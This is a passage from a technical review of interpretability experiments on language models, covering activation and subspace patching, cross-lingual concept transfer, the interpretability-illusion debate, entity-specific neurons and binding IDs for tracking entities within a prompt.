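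Naming a language and writing in it may not need the same information. A model writing an English article about Spanish grammar has to represent Spanish without switching to it, which would be hard if the vector for the concept also controlled the output language. We should therefore expect the model to represent the concept of a language somewhat separately from the choice of output language, however it represents countries.

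Attention heads found in other models are a candidate for the second source. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) patched attention heads in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Each prompt had a continuation in French, German, Italian or Spanish, preceded by a context in either English or the same language as the continuation. Within each model, the same few heads, mostly in later layers, had the largest effects for all four languages. If Claude has similar heads, they could keep it writing in Spanish while the question tokens indicate French.

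A decisive version would apply the swap at every token in all four tasks, including the passage and each newly written word. If the model then wrote in French, continuation must have depended on the same direction at tokens the original swap missed. If it still wrote in Spanish, the next step would be to patch whatever controls the output language, perhaps those attention heads. If the model then wrote in French but still called the passage Spanish, the double dissociation would be complete.

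### Line breaks and the number of characters in a line

The other experiment avoids the problem of unpatched tokens. Gurnee and colleagues used eleven passages with line breaks at a regular width. The model had one of three tasks: continue the text, which required breaking the line at about the right column; state how many characters a line contained; or give the first letter of that number. At every token, they swapped the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for the corresponding numbers in the sixties.

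| Task, for one of the passages | Before the swap | After the swap | Number words in the J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | Line breaks at about the right column | No change | None |
| State the number of characters | 46 | 65 | At 20 tokens |
| Give the first letter of the number | F | S | At more than 20 tokens |

The other passages gave the same pattern. The swap covered every token, so the line break cannot have depended on an unpatched version of the same vectors elsewhere in the prompt.

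However, the last column weakens the swap as evidence. Swapping vectors that are almost absent from an activation changes almost nothing, so the line break would stay where it was even if the model could respond to those vectors. The better evidence for a separate representation is that the model breaks lines correctly when the J-lens shows no numbers, so it must represent the width in some other form.

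It is uncertain how well the number vectors capture the count, even when the model has to state it. They must capture something, because the answer moved into the sixties, but the exact counterpart of 46 would have been 66. In the main experiment, normal-strength swaps between number words never worked. When a prompt told Opus 4.5 to work out the line width silently, the J-lens's leading number readout matched the true width in 14 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the wording of the instruction.

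The model may keep one running count rather than two, storing it in a non-verbal form, using it to break lines, and converting it into a number word only when a question calls for one. The number word would then be a downstream copy of the count, so changing the word could not affect the line break. Gurnee and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe the model as bringing information into J-lens form on demand.

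To test this, researchers would have to patch the count that the model uses while continuing text. They could average activations separately over passages with lines of about 46 and about 66 characters, then swap the difference between the averages. If both the line break and the stated number changed, the two tasks would probably have a common source. If only the line break changed, the model would more likely have a separate count for each task. Clamping the number-word vectors during the same swap would show whether the stated number depends on them. The results that Nanda's team replicated in Qwen include neither the language experiment nor this one.

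### When timing looks like a separate copy

Gurnee and colleagues also found a dissociation involving countries. They wrote sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The model had to name either the country the sentence described or one it did *not* describe. On 63 items the model handled well, they deleted the vector for the implied concept at different depths.

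Deleting the concept's representation between 38 and 54 per cent of the way through the model hardly affected the naming task, but it made the model about five times as likely to say the concept when it was supposed to avoid it. Deleting the representation between 75 and 92 per cent of the way through made the model less likely to say the concept in either task.

This could mean that the model has one representation of France for naming it and another for avoiding it. Or the model may have a single representation that later layers rebuild from the rest of the sentence, soon enough for the model to say "France" but too late for the model to suppress it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could delete the vector early and clamp it at zero in every later layer until the model answers.

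In another test, the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They tracked the J-lens vector for "python" and a probe for real Python code with its J-space component removed. Three similar tests covered verb tense, part of speech and capitalisation. The instruction usually raised the J-lens measure by several standard deviations but moved the probe by about one standard deviation or less. Real examples moved the probe by three to six standard deviations, sometimes without bringing the property's name near the top of the J-lens readout. These results show that the model can hold two kinds of information about a property. But a probe only reads activations, so the test doesn't establish which kind the model uses to write the next line of code.

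### Moving a concept between languages

Researchers can also keep the task the same and change the language. A model might represent "France", "Francia" and "法国" with one vector or with a different one for each language. To find out, they insert an activation from a prompt in one language into a prompt in another. If the model then outputs the first prompt's concept in the second prompt's language, the activation must represent that concept in a form the model can use in the second language.

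In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested substitution with simple words in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Each prompt contained five example translations and then a word to translate. The word was "book" in one prompt, to be translated from German to Italian, and "lemon" in another, to be translated from French to Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time.

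| Layer of the patch | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without the patch |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The last token therefore encoded the output language several layers before it encoded the word to translate. A patch in the late layers transfers a finished Italian answer, so it provides little evidence about whether the concept is independent of language.

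The researchers took activations from a German-to-Italian prompt and patched them into the last token of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and every later one. When the patch began at layer 15 or earlier, the model wrote "book" in Chinese, so the activations had supplied a concept that the model could express in a third language.

Two explanations remained. The model might represent the concept separately from the language, or it might represent "book in German" as a unit and have a way of translating that unit into Chinese. To distinguish them, Dumas and colleagues averaged activations for the same concept over five prompts with different pairs of languages. If each activation is the sum of a concept vector $z_C$ and a vector for the input language, the average is

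$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_i = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\text{language } i}.$$

Averaging a concept's representations across languages raised the probability of the right Chinese word, while averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not. The average keeps the concept at full strength and mixes only the languages. If concept and language formed a single unit, averaging across languages should have produced a confusing mixture of both. Averaging across languages also helped in the other models tested, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

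One of the five averaged prompts translated from Chinese, so the average included an activation from a Chinese word. The patch from a single German-to-Italian prompt doesn't have this problem. More seriously, both patches replaced the whole activation at the word. That activation might already contain translations into several languages, just as an activation for France might contain its capital and currency. Storing several translations together seems wasteful, but the experiment can't rule it out.

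Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the test on 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, using 256 pairs of concepts. They left English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average, which removes the overlap with Chinese. In one example, the prompt asked the model to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. With activations for "mill" from Spanish-to-English and Polish-to-Russian prompts patched in, the model wrote "moulin", French for "mill". For most pairs of languages, the patched model produced the inserted concept at least as accurately as it normally translated that concept, even early in training. Patching helped more when the output was in English than in Chinese or Russian, so the shared representation seems to be more accessible in some languages than in others.

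Their checks by native speakers suggest that averaging can help by resolving an ambiguity, without necessarily improving the model's ability to translate. The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. The model translated it as "avocado" without the patch and as the expected "attorney" with it, because the average came from languages in which the two meanings have different words. When the inserted activation came from the same pair of languages as the target prompt, accuracy was no better than in ordinary translation and sometimes worse. Körner and colleagues infer that the patch did not completely overwrite the original word and that some information about it survived elsewhere.

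### Narrower swaps across languages

Replacing only part of an activation gives more specific evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for finding an antonym with features for finding a synonym, the model gave a synonym in each language. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave each language's word for "cold". The model could therefore combine the same inserted concept with any of the three output languages.

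Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test with J-lens vectors. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Sonnet 4.5 answered 大 ("big"), and its middle layers contained the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to 长 ("long").

Nanda, in a commentary published with Dehaene and Naccache's, suspects that this result could be partly spurious. He expects the vectors for "big" and 大 to be similar, differing mainly in a language component. If so, swapping the English words would also directly affect the Chinese answer. His team compared English swaps with swaps of the corresponding Chinese words in Qwen 3.6 27B, and he counts the multilingual result among those that replicated.

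*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) patched attention heads in Aya Expanse and Llama during translation and found that the output changed less when the patch inserted or replaced English than when it involved only other languages. The paper suggests that these models use English as a more neutral way to represent meaning. A swap that works between English and another language is therefore weaker evidence for a universal concept than one that works between, for example, Estonian and Chinese.

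### Shared concepts do not guarantee shared facts

A model may connect "France" and "Франция" to the same concept but still store some facts about France separately for each language. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*. They changed the weights of 7-billion-parameter models to make them answer a question falsely in one language, then asked for the same fact in 12 others.

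For each pair of languages, consistency is the percentage of facts the model answers correctly in the first language that it also answers correctly in the second. Sharing is the percentage of successful edits in the first language that also produce the false answer in the second. For languages with different scripts, BLOOM-7B averaged 36 per cent on consistency but only 8.4 per cent on sharing. It often answered correctly in both languages, yet an edit made in one rarely carried over to the other. Sharing was highest between languages with the same script.

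"France" and "Франция" are in different scripts, so they consist of different tokens and begin as different vectors. An edit that responds to one spelling may never take effect for the other, even if the model later forms the same concept from both. The low figure is therefore evidence against a single stored fact that the model retrieves by the same route in every language, but it doesn't show that the later activations differ.

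Newer work leaves this unresolved. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) found that recall in six languages depended on early layers at the last token of the subject's name. Different languages could still have different vectors at that location. *CLM-Bench* (2026) found that edits in two languages had directions that barely overlapped, and that editing in both gave almost exactly the sum of the separate edits. This result is consistent with separate storage, although editing may store facts differently than ordinary training does. Elhelo and colleagues consider it largely unknown whether languages share the parameters that store facts.

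### Testing language and task together

The evidence for shared concepts comes mostly from translation and direct questions, while the evidence for separate representations comes from tasks where the model continues a text. These findings are compatible, because a model could use one vector for France whenever it answers a question about the country, in any language, and a different representation when the country only influences the next word of a story.

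The design of *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) could serve as the cross-language half of a test. The paper patches country–capital facts in six languages between separately trained models, after rotating one model's activations to match the other's. Its controls include unrotated activations and random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. It counts any rise in the log-probability of the inserted country's capital, which is much easier to achieve than a change in the top answer.

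The other half would need a routine task that depends on the country. Researchers could write a travel story set in France, in English and in Spanish, that stops just before a character pays for a meal. They could either ask the model which currency the country uses or let it continue the story. They would first change the country in the text to Japan and check that the currency changes in both the answer and the continuation. Then they would restore France in the text and replace its internal representation with Japan's at every token, including the ones the model generates.

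If the model answered "yen" in both languages but still had the character pay in euros, the swapped representation would be shared across languages but not sufficient for routine prediction. If the character also paid in yen, the story would provide no evidence of a separate copy. If the answer changed only in the language used to find the swap direction, the evidence for a concept shared across languages would be weaker for countries than for books and lemons.

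## Replacing single neurons and learned subspaces

When researchers replace a model's whole activation for Paris with its activation for Tokyo, the model's answers about the city's country, language and continent may all change. Suppose that replacing only part of the activation makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French and live in Europe. Then the answers changed together in the full swap only because it replaced several separable representations at once. If researchers find no such partial swap, it is more likely that the answers depend on a shared representation, though the researchers may have missed the right part of the activation.

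An activation in a medium-sized model has about 4,000 numbers, and the representation of a city's country could lie along any combination of them.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search learns which combination to swap. It looks for a subspace, which is a set of $k$ perpendicular directions within the activation. If these directions, each of length 1, are the rows of a matrix $W$, the swap is

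$$h' = h_{\text{Paris}} + W^\top W\,(h_{\text{Tokyo}} - h_{\text{Paris}}).$$

Multiplying by $W^\top W$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. The new activation therefore has Tokyo's values inside the subspace and Paris's values outside it.

The search starts with arbitrary directions. Researchers give the model a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of", make the swap, and measure the probability of "Asia". Gradient descent then adjusts the directions to raise that probability, while the model's weights stay fixed. After repeating this for many pairs of cities, researchers test the subspace on cities or prompts not used in the search.

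As in the toy model with four readers, a search that rewards only the change to "Asia" may also change the language and the timezone. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a multi-task version that also penalises changes to the city's other attributes.

### What RAVEL could separate

RAVEL is a benchmark for methods that isolate one attribute of an entity from its other attributes. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. A city's attributes, for example, are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and timezone.

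The benchmark gives each method two scores. "Cause" is the percentage of swaps that change the intended attribute to the other entity's value. "Iso" is the percentage of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over all the other attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and swapped activations at the last token of the entity's name.

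| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variation) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features) | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over individual coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
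| Multi-task distributed alignment search | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An unmodified model would score about 50, because the other attributes would all stay the same and the intended one would hardly ever change, so even the best method's 60.1 on new entities is a modest result. That figure is an average over attributes whose scores differ widely. The next table gives the two underlying scores for four of them, again on new entities.

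| Attribute | Ordinary search: intended change | Ordinary search: others unchanged | Multi-task search: intended change | Multi-task search: others unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's country | 84% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| City's continent | 86% | 67% | 69% | 92% |
| City's language | 74% | 36% | 52% | 86% |
| Verb's past tense | 92% | 12% | 1% | 88% |

For cities, the penalty greatly reduced unwanted changes but also moderately reduced the intended one. This suggests that much of the joint change under an ordinary search came from including more of the activation than was needed to change the attribute. But even when five other attributes stay unchanged 83 per cent of the time on average, one of them can still usually change. Huang and colleagues found that the penalty allowed them to separate language from continent, but country and language remained hard to separate.

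A city's country often determines its language, which might explain why a single subspace affects both. But latitude and longitude were also hard to separate, and neither determines the other. The same pairs were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, so the cause is probably not one method's training objective.

The verbs are a better candidate for a shared variable. The ordinary search found a subspace that nearly always changed the past tense but also changed most other attributes, and the penalty eliminated almost all of the intended changes. A model needs the verb "expand" to produce both "expanded" and "expands", and it may well use the same representation for both. But separate representations may exist that the search missed. The multi-task search did change the past tense in 17 per cent of trials with familiar verbs and new prompts.

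For the country subspace, the share of other attributes that stayed unchanged also rose with depth, from about 50 per cent at layer 8 to 80 per cent at layer 16. This fits entity enrichment. An early activation may mainly identify the city, while a later one holds several of its attributes in a form that lets them be separated.

### A direction that works only when patched

These conclusions assume that the model normally uses the learned subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that swapping a subspace can produce the predicted answer without changing the representation the model normally uses to produce that answer.

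Their argument needs only three internal numbers. Suppose the first is 1 for France and −1 for China, and the model uses it to choose the capital. The second has the same values, but nothing reads it. The third is always 0, although later layers would respond strongly if it ever changed. The activations are then

$$h_{\text{France}} = (1,1,0), \qquad h_{\text{China}} = (-1,-1,0),$$

and the model computes the score $y = h_1 + 2h_3$. It answers "Paris" if the score is positive and "Beijing" if it is negative.

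The direction $v = (0,1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ weights the second and third numbers equally. France and China differ along $v$ because they differ in the second number. Replacing France's value along $v$ with China's subtracts 1 from both the second and third numbers, which produces $(1,0,-1)$ and a score of −1.

| What the patch copies from China | Resulting activation | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
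| Nothing | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | Paris |
| First number | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | Beijing |
| Second number | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | Paris |
| Third number | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | Paris |
| Value along $v$ | (1, 0, −1) | −1 | Beijing |
| Second and third numbers together | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | Paris |

The second number differs between the countries but doesn't affect the answer, while the third affects the answer but is normally constant. Patching along $v$ uses the difference in the second number to change the third, and the result looks exactly like a swap of the number the model uses. Copying the second and third numbers together has no effect, even though that larger patch includes $v$, because each number then takes a value it has in an ordinary prompt about China.

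The same pattern turned up in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Lisa and Max went to the park and Max gave a flower to". Earlier work had traced the circuit that identifies the repeated name, and it did not include the MLP in layer 8. Distributed alignment search still found a direction in this MLP. Swapping that direction lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by about 1.3, while swapping the MLP's whole activation raised it by about 0.4. The search also found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights.

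The illusion is a particular worry for the multi-task search because it could make a shared variable look separable. If a model uses one variable for both country and language, swapping that variable can't satisfy a search that must change the country and preserve the language. But a dormant pathway that affects only the country answer could satisfy that search.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition is too broad, showing that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way the experiments trained and evaluated the subspaces. This second objection concerns how often real models contain such pathways and how readily a search exploits them, which later experiments have begun to measure.

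### Activations outside the normal range

Any patch can trigger dormant pathways if it creates an activation unlike those from ordinary prompts. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found such activations after difference-of-means patches, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and distributed alignment search. They also note that some feature-based experiments, including those in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, multiply a feature's normal value by as much as 15.

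Copying ordinary values can still produce an activation outside the normal range. Suppose all activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius $r$, with one activation at the disc's right edge and another at its top edge. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc.

This is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference. It is harmful to a claim about the model's normal mechanism if the patch activates something that ordinary inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which one unit computes

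$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Inputs of class A have activations $(1,0,1,0)$ or $(0,1,1,0)$, and those of class B have $(0,0,1,0)$ or $(0,0,1,1)$. The unit outputs 0 for all four. Adding the difference between the class averages, $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$, to the first B activation gives $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$. The unit now outputs 0.5, and that alone changes the network's decision from B to A. For the second B activation, the same patch works through a unit that class A normally uses.

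So a difference-of-means swap can activate a hidden pathway without being trained to produce an answer. Grant and colleagues also show that a patch can seem harmless in one context and change the decision in another. This is a reason to vary both the questions and the prompts for each question when testing country swaps.

Distributed alignment search can produce patched activations that differ from natural ones. To reduce this difference, researchers added a training term that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small weight on this term brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing the success rate. The researchers caution that smaller deviations can still activate hidden pathways.

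Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often this happens by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After a swap, they switched a pathway off to see whether the new answer depended on it.

When the model had to choose "he" or "she" and the planted pathways involved neurons leaving their normal range, distributed alignment search relied mainly on those pathways in 81 to 100 per cent of its successes. It relied on them less when the model had to choose singular or plural verbs, especially in GPT-2. On the pronoun task, patched activations tended to be closer to their nearest natural neighbours in successes through planted pathways than in genuine ones, so a large distance was not a reliable sign of a planted pathway.

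Liu and Chen then looked for similar behaviour in unmodified models. They clamped each later neuron to the range it occupies in ordinary runs that give the same answer, and measured how much support the new answer lost. Among successful whole swaps, difference-of-means swaps and ordinary subspace searches, at most 0.8 per cent relied heavily on activity outside that range. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that the illusion is uncommon in practice. However, the check had detected at most 2.6 per cent of planted cases in which only the combination of neurons was abnormal, compared with 80 to 94 per cent of those in which individual neurons left their range.

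In Qwen2.5-7B, they also prevented the search from using the direction it had first found or the largest components of the activation. About 30 per cent of the remaining successes on verb agreement then relied on neuron activations outside their normal range. Requiring a country subspace that doesn't affect language is a similar restriction, because it also rules out the most natural solution. RAVEL's separations would be more convincing if they survived the same clamping test.

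In matched GPT-2 runs on the pronoun task, a penalty for abnormal activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that depended mainly on detectable planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 per cent. But when the search could not use the genuine representation, at least 92 per cent of its successes on that task depended on these pathways even with the penalty.

### Neurons that respond to one entity

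An MLP neuron is a smaller and more definite target than a learned subspace. It detects a pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its activation. Huang and colleagues took their results as a reason to go beyond neuron-level analysis, but their mask selected coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons, and there is no special reason to expect those coordinates to correspond to concepts. Researchers have since regained interest in MLP neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also found that MLP neurons are sparse and can be described concisely.

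Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for individual neurons that give a model access to one entity. The title alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Their prompts named an attribute and an entity, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they measured how far each neuron's activation was above or below its average on 399 unrelated prompts, in standard deviations. Calling this number $z$, they ranked neurons by

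$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}.$$

Neurons that respond both strongly and consistently score higher. In an invented example where two neurons have an average $z$ of 10, the one whose $z$ varies by 2 scores 50 and the one whose $z$ varies by 5 scores 20.

Researchers found a top neuron for each of 200 popular entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 per cent of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. Most spellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a neuron, as did "Paris" written in different scripts.

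Some of the neurons may respond to a word in the name more than to the entity. The published list assigns one neuron to both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another to both Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers took their measurements at that word.

Yona and colleagues suppressed each neuron by multiplying its activation by factors as low as −3. Suppressing the Obama neuron reduced recall about Obama to 0.123, on a scale where 1 is normal recall and 0 is the level with an unfamiliar name in place of his. Recall about Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test that required a substantial, entity-specific loss without general damage to the model. The neurons for Paris and Beijing passed, but the one for China did not.

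They describe the neurons as necessary for recall, but multiplying an activation by −3 makes the neuron write the opposite of its usual vector at three times the strength. This could outweigh other neurons that still identify Obama correctly. Setting the activation to zero would only remove the neuron's contribution, so it would be a better test of whether the neuron is necessary for recall.

To test whether one neuron was enough to recover an answer, the researchers replaced the entity's name in the question with "X". They set the activation at "X" to an average over entities, then turned on the neuron chosen for that entity. With the name present, the model had answered 109 of the 262 available questions correctly, meaning that the answer's first token was among the model's five most likely. Turning on the entity's neuron recovered the answer for 63.3 per cent of those 109 questions. The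 average activation alone and another entity's neuron each recovered 1.8 per cent.

The controls make it unlikely that just any strong intervention would have worked. But the researchers tried strengths of up to 200 times the normal difference from the average and chose the best one for each entity, which probably gave a higher success rate than a fixed strength would have. The larger values may also take the model far outside its normal range.

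The evidence that a single neuron gives access to many facts about an entity is much weaker than the headline result suggests. The 109 questions covered 79 entities, with at most two questions each, so 49 entities had one usable question and 30 had two. A single neuron's effect on the model's answer about Obama's spouse doesn't show that the neuron gives access to everything the model knows about him.

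The effect also varied greatly between models. The counts in the table are out of 200 entities. The activation test could use up to five neurons per entity, although one was nearly always enough in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Passed the suppression test | Also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
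| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the original for 190 entities, and 123 passed the suppression test. The causal effects were weaker in Qwen3-8B. In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also reduced recall about the control entity.

### Many neurons for one fact

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was spread over a largely intelligible set of neurons.

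They looked mainly at what each neuron writes, using the J-lens to interpret its output vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to respond to unrelated inputs but adds the same name each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

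The two studies could describe different stages of recall. An early neuron might identify the entity, while many later neurons respond to that identity and each contribute some information about it. Activating the early neuron could then recover several facts, even though breaking any one fact at the later stage would require changing many neurons.

But if all recall about Obama depended on a single trigger, switching it off should break every fact about him. This is hard to reconcile with Shone and Dunlap's result that breaking a fact usually takes many neurons, unless their method tends to overlook triggers. It might, because a neuron that identifies Obama need not directly promote "Michelle" or "Hawaii", so a search based on contributions to the answer could miss it. Alternatively, several early neurons may identify him, and only the strong negative push in Yona and colleagues' experiment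 overcomes the others.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by using both methods on the same entity in Qwen2.5-7B. They would first set the entity's proposed trigger to zero and ask the model about many more than two attributes. If all the answers were wrong, the trigger would be necessary for them. They would then replace the name with "X", activate the trigger, and clamp the later neurons associated with one attribute. If only that answer was wrong, one trigger would activate separate stores.

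The simplest explanation may be that models differ. Shone and Dunlap found the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models where Yona and colleagues' activation test worked least often, for only five of 40 entities. Hochman and colleagues also found alternative paths for most facts in that model. The model may spread an entity's identity over many neurons from the start, with no single trigger for most entities.

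## Substitutions that test how entities are bound to attributes within a prompt

Suppose a prompt reads "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Where does Alice live?" To answer "Paris", a language model has to track which person goes with which city, a problem researchers call binding. Experiments on such prompts avoid one worry about factual recall, which is that the model may load "Paris" from its weights into its activation for France. It can't do the same for Alice, because her pairing with Paris first appears in the prompt.

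Word order can also rule out the possibility that a swap at "Alice" changed the answer by inserting the new city. If the name comes before the city in both prompts, as "Alice" comes before "Paris", the vector at the name can't contain the city. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) point out in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* that the vector can still contain an address, which is a label that the model also attaches to the city and later uses to find it.

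### Exchanging the labels that link names to countries

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models use such labels, which they call binding IDs. In their main example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model is asked which city one of them lives in. The model needs a stored fact to get from Thailand to Bangkok, but only the prompt links Bob to Thailand. They hypothesized that the model answers in three steps.

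1. It gives each pair a label, 0 for the first pair and 1 for the second, whatever the names and countries are.
2. It adds a vector for that label to the activations of both the name and the country.
3. When the question mentions Bob, it looks for the country whose label matches his.

In symbols, the activations for name $e$ and country $a$ in pair $k$ are

$$Z_e = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_a = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

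where $f_E$ and $f_A$ represent the name and the country alone, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the two vectors for label $k$.

In an experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30B, researchers replaced the activations at one country in a prompt with those of a different country from the same place in another prompt. The model then gave the new country's capital for the person paired with the original country, and its answer about the other person stayed the same. The researchers held the activations at later names and countries fixed during the swap, so the change couldn't act through copies there. In another test, they altered the position information so that the two names gradually moved past each other. This hardly affected the answers, so the label that links a name to its country is not simply the token's current location.

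To move the labels alone, they averaged the activations of second countries over 500 samples and subtracted the average for first countries. This averages out the individual countries and leaves an estimate of $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Adding this vector to the first country and subtracting it from the second swaps their labels without moving the countries. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now give Bangkok as Alice's home and Paris as Bob's. Swapping the labels on the names should have the same effect, and doing both swaps should restore the original answers, because the labels match again.

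The table gives accuracy against the original pairing. The measure compares only the two answers in the prompt, so guessing would score about 0.5, and a score near 0 means the answers swapped.

| Labels exchanged | First person | Second person | Random vectors of the same length, first person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| On the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| On the names | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
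| On both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The last row is the most persuasive because an intervention that only damaged the activations, or pushed the model towards "Bangkok", would not become harmless when combined with another of the same kind.

Feng and Steinhardt also tested which vectors can serve as labels in LLaMA 13B. They erased the existing labels, which reduced accuracy to chance, and gave each pair a new vector made by combining estimated label vectors in various proportions. Many of these combinations restored accuracy, including some with negative proportions. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent when the two pairs' vectors were close together, but the model reliably distinguished the pairs when the vectors were far apart. The labels therefore seem to occupy a continuous subspace in which the distance between them affects how well the model can distinguish the pairs.

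Labels also transferred between tasks. With three pairs in the prompt, chance accuracy was 0.33. Accuracy was 0.88 with label vectors estimated from the same capitals task, 0.80 with vectors from a task about fruits, 0.71 with vectors from a task about coloured shapes, and 0.47 with vectors from short biographies. This suggests that the model uses similar labels for different kinds of information. The labels may not be identical, since an approximate label could be enough to tell three pairs apart. In one question-answering task, the model bound entities and attributes another way, so the mechanism is not universal.

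In a complementary experiment, Zhang and McCoy kept the role the same and changed its content. They patched activations between sentences such as "the linguist will see the student" and "the actor will see the student". They then replaced each patch with one calculated from their model of contents and roles, rather than copied from the other sentence. Across layers and tokens, the calculated patches had almost the same effects as the real ones, with correlations of at least 0.9998 in three language models. The real patches therefore seem to have worked by changing the subject, although the calculated difference may include anything else that regularly accompanies "linguist" as a subject.

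### Pointers, addresses and what they retrieve

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced how a model uses such labels to find an answer. Its stories involved two characters who can't see each other's actions. In a typical one, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla then fills another with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes her container holds.

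They describe a recurring procedure called a lookback, in which the model copies the same label to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token acts as an address and is stored alongside some useful information, the payload. Attention matches this address to the copy at the later token, which acts as a pointer, and brings the payload to that token.

In these stories, the model retrieves information twice. The vector at "coffee" contains addresses meaning roughly "second character" and "second object", with the payload "second drink". The question about Carla supplies matching pointers at the final token, which retrieve "second drink". That payload then serves as a pointer that retrieves the word "coffee".

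To separate pointer from payload, Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story with the characters in reverse order and new drinks, so that Carla's drink came first and was tea. They copied the vector at the final token from this story into the original one, in Llama 3 70B. The result depended on the layer:

| Layer of the patch | Answer | What the vector carried |
|---|---|---|
| 34–52 | "Beer" | A pointer to the first drink |
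| After 56 | "Tea" | The retrieved word |

"Beer" isn't the correct answer to either question, so the patch can't have inserted a finished answer. Instead, it directed the model to the first drink in the original story. Four or more layers later, a patch at the same token transfers the content instead of the address. This is a good reason to choose source prompts whose answer differs from the content at the same address in the original prompt.

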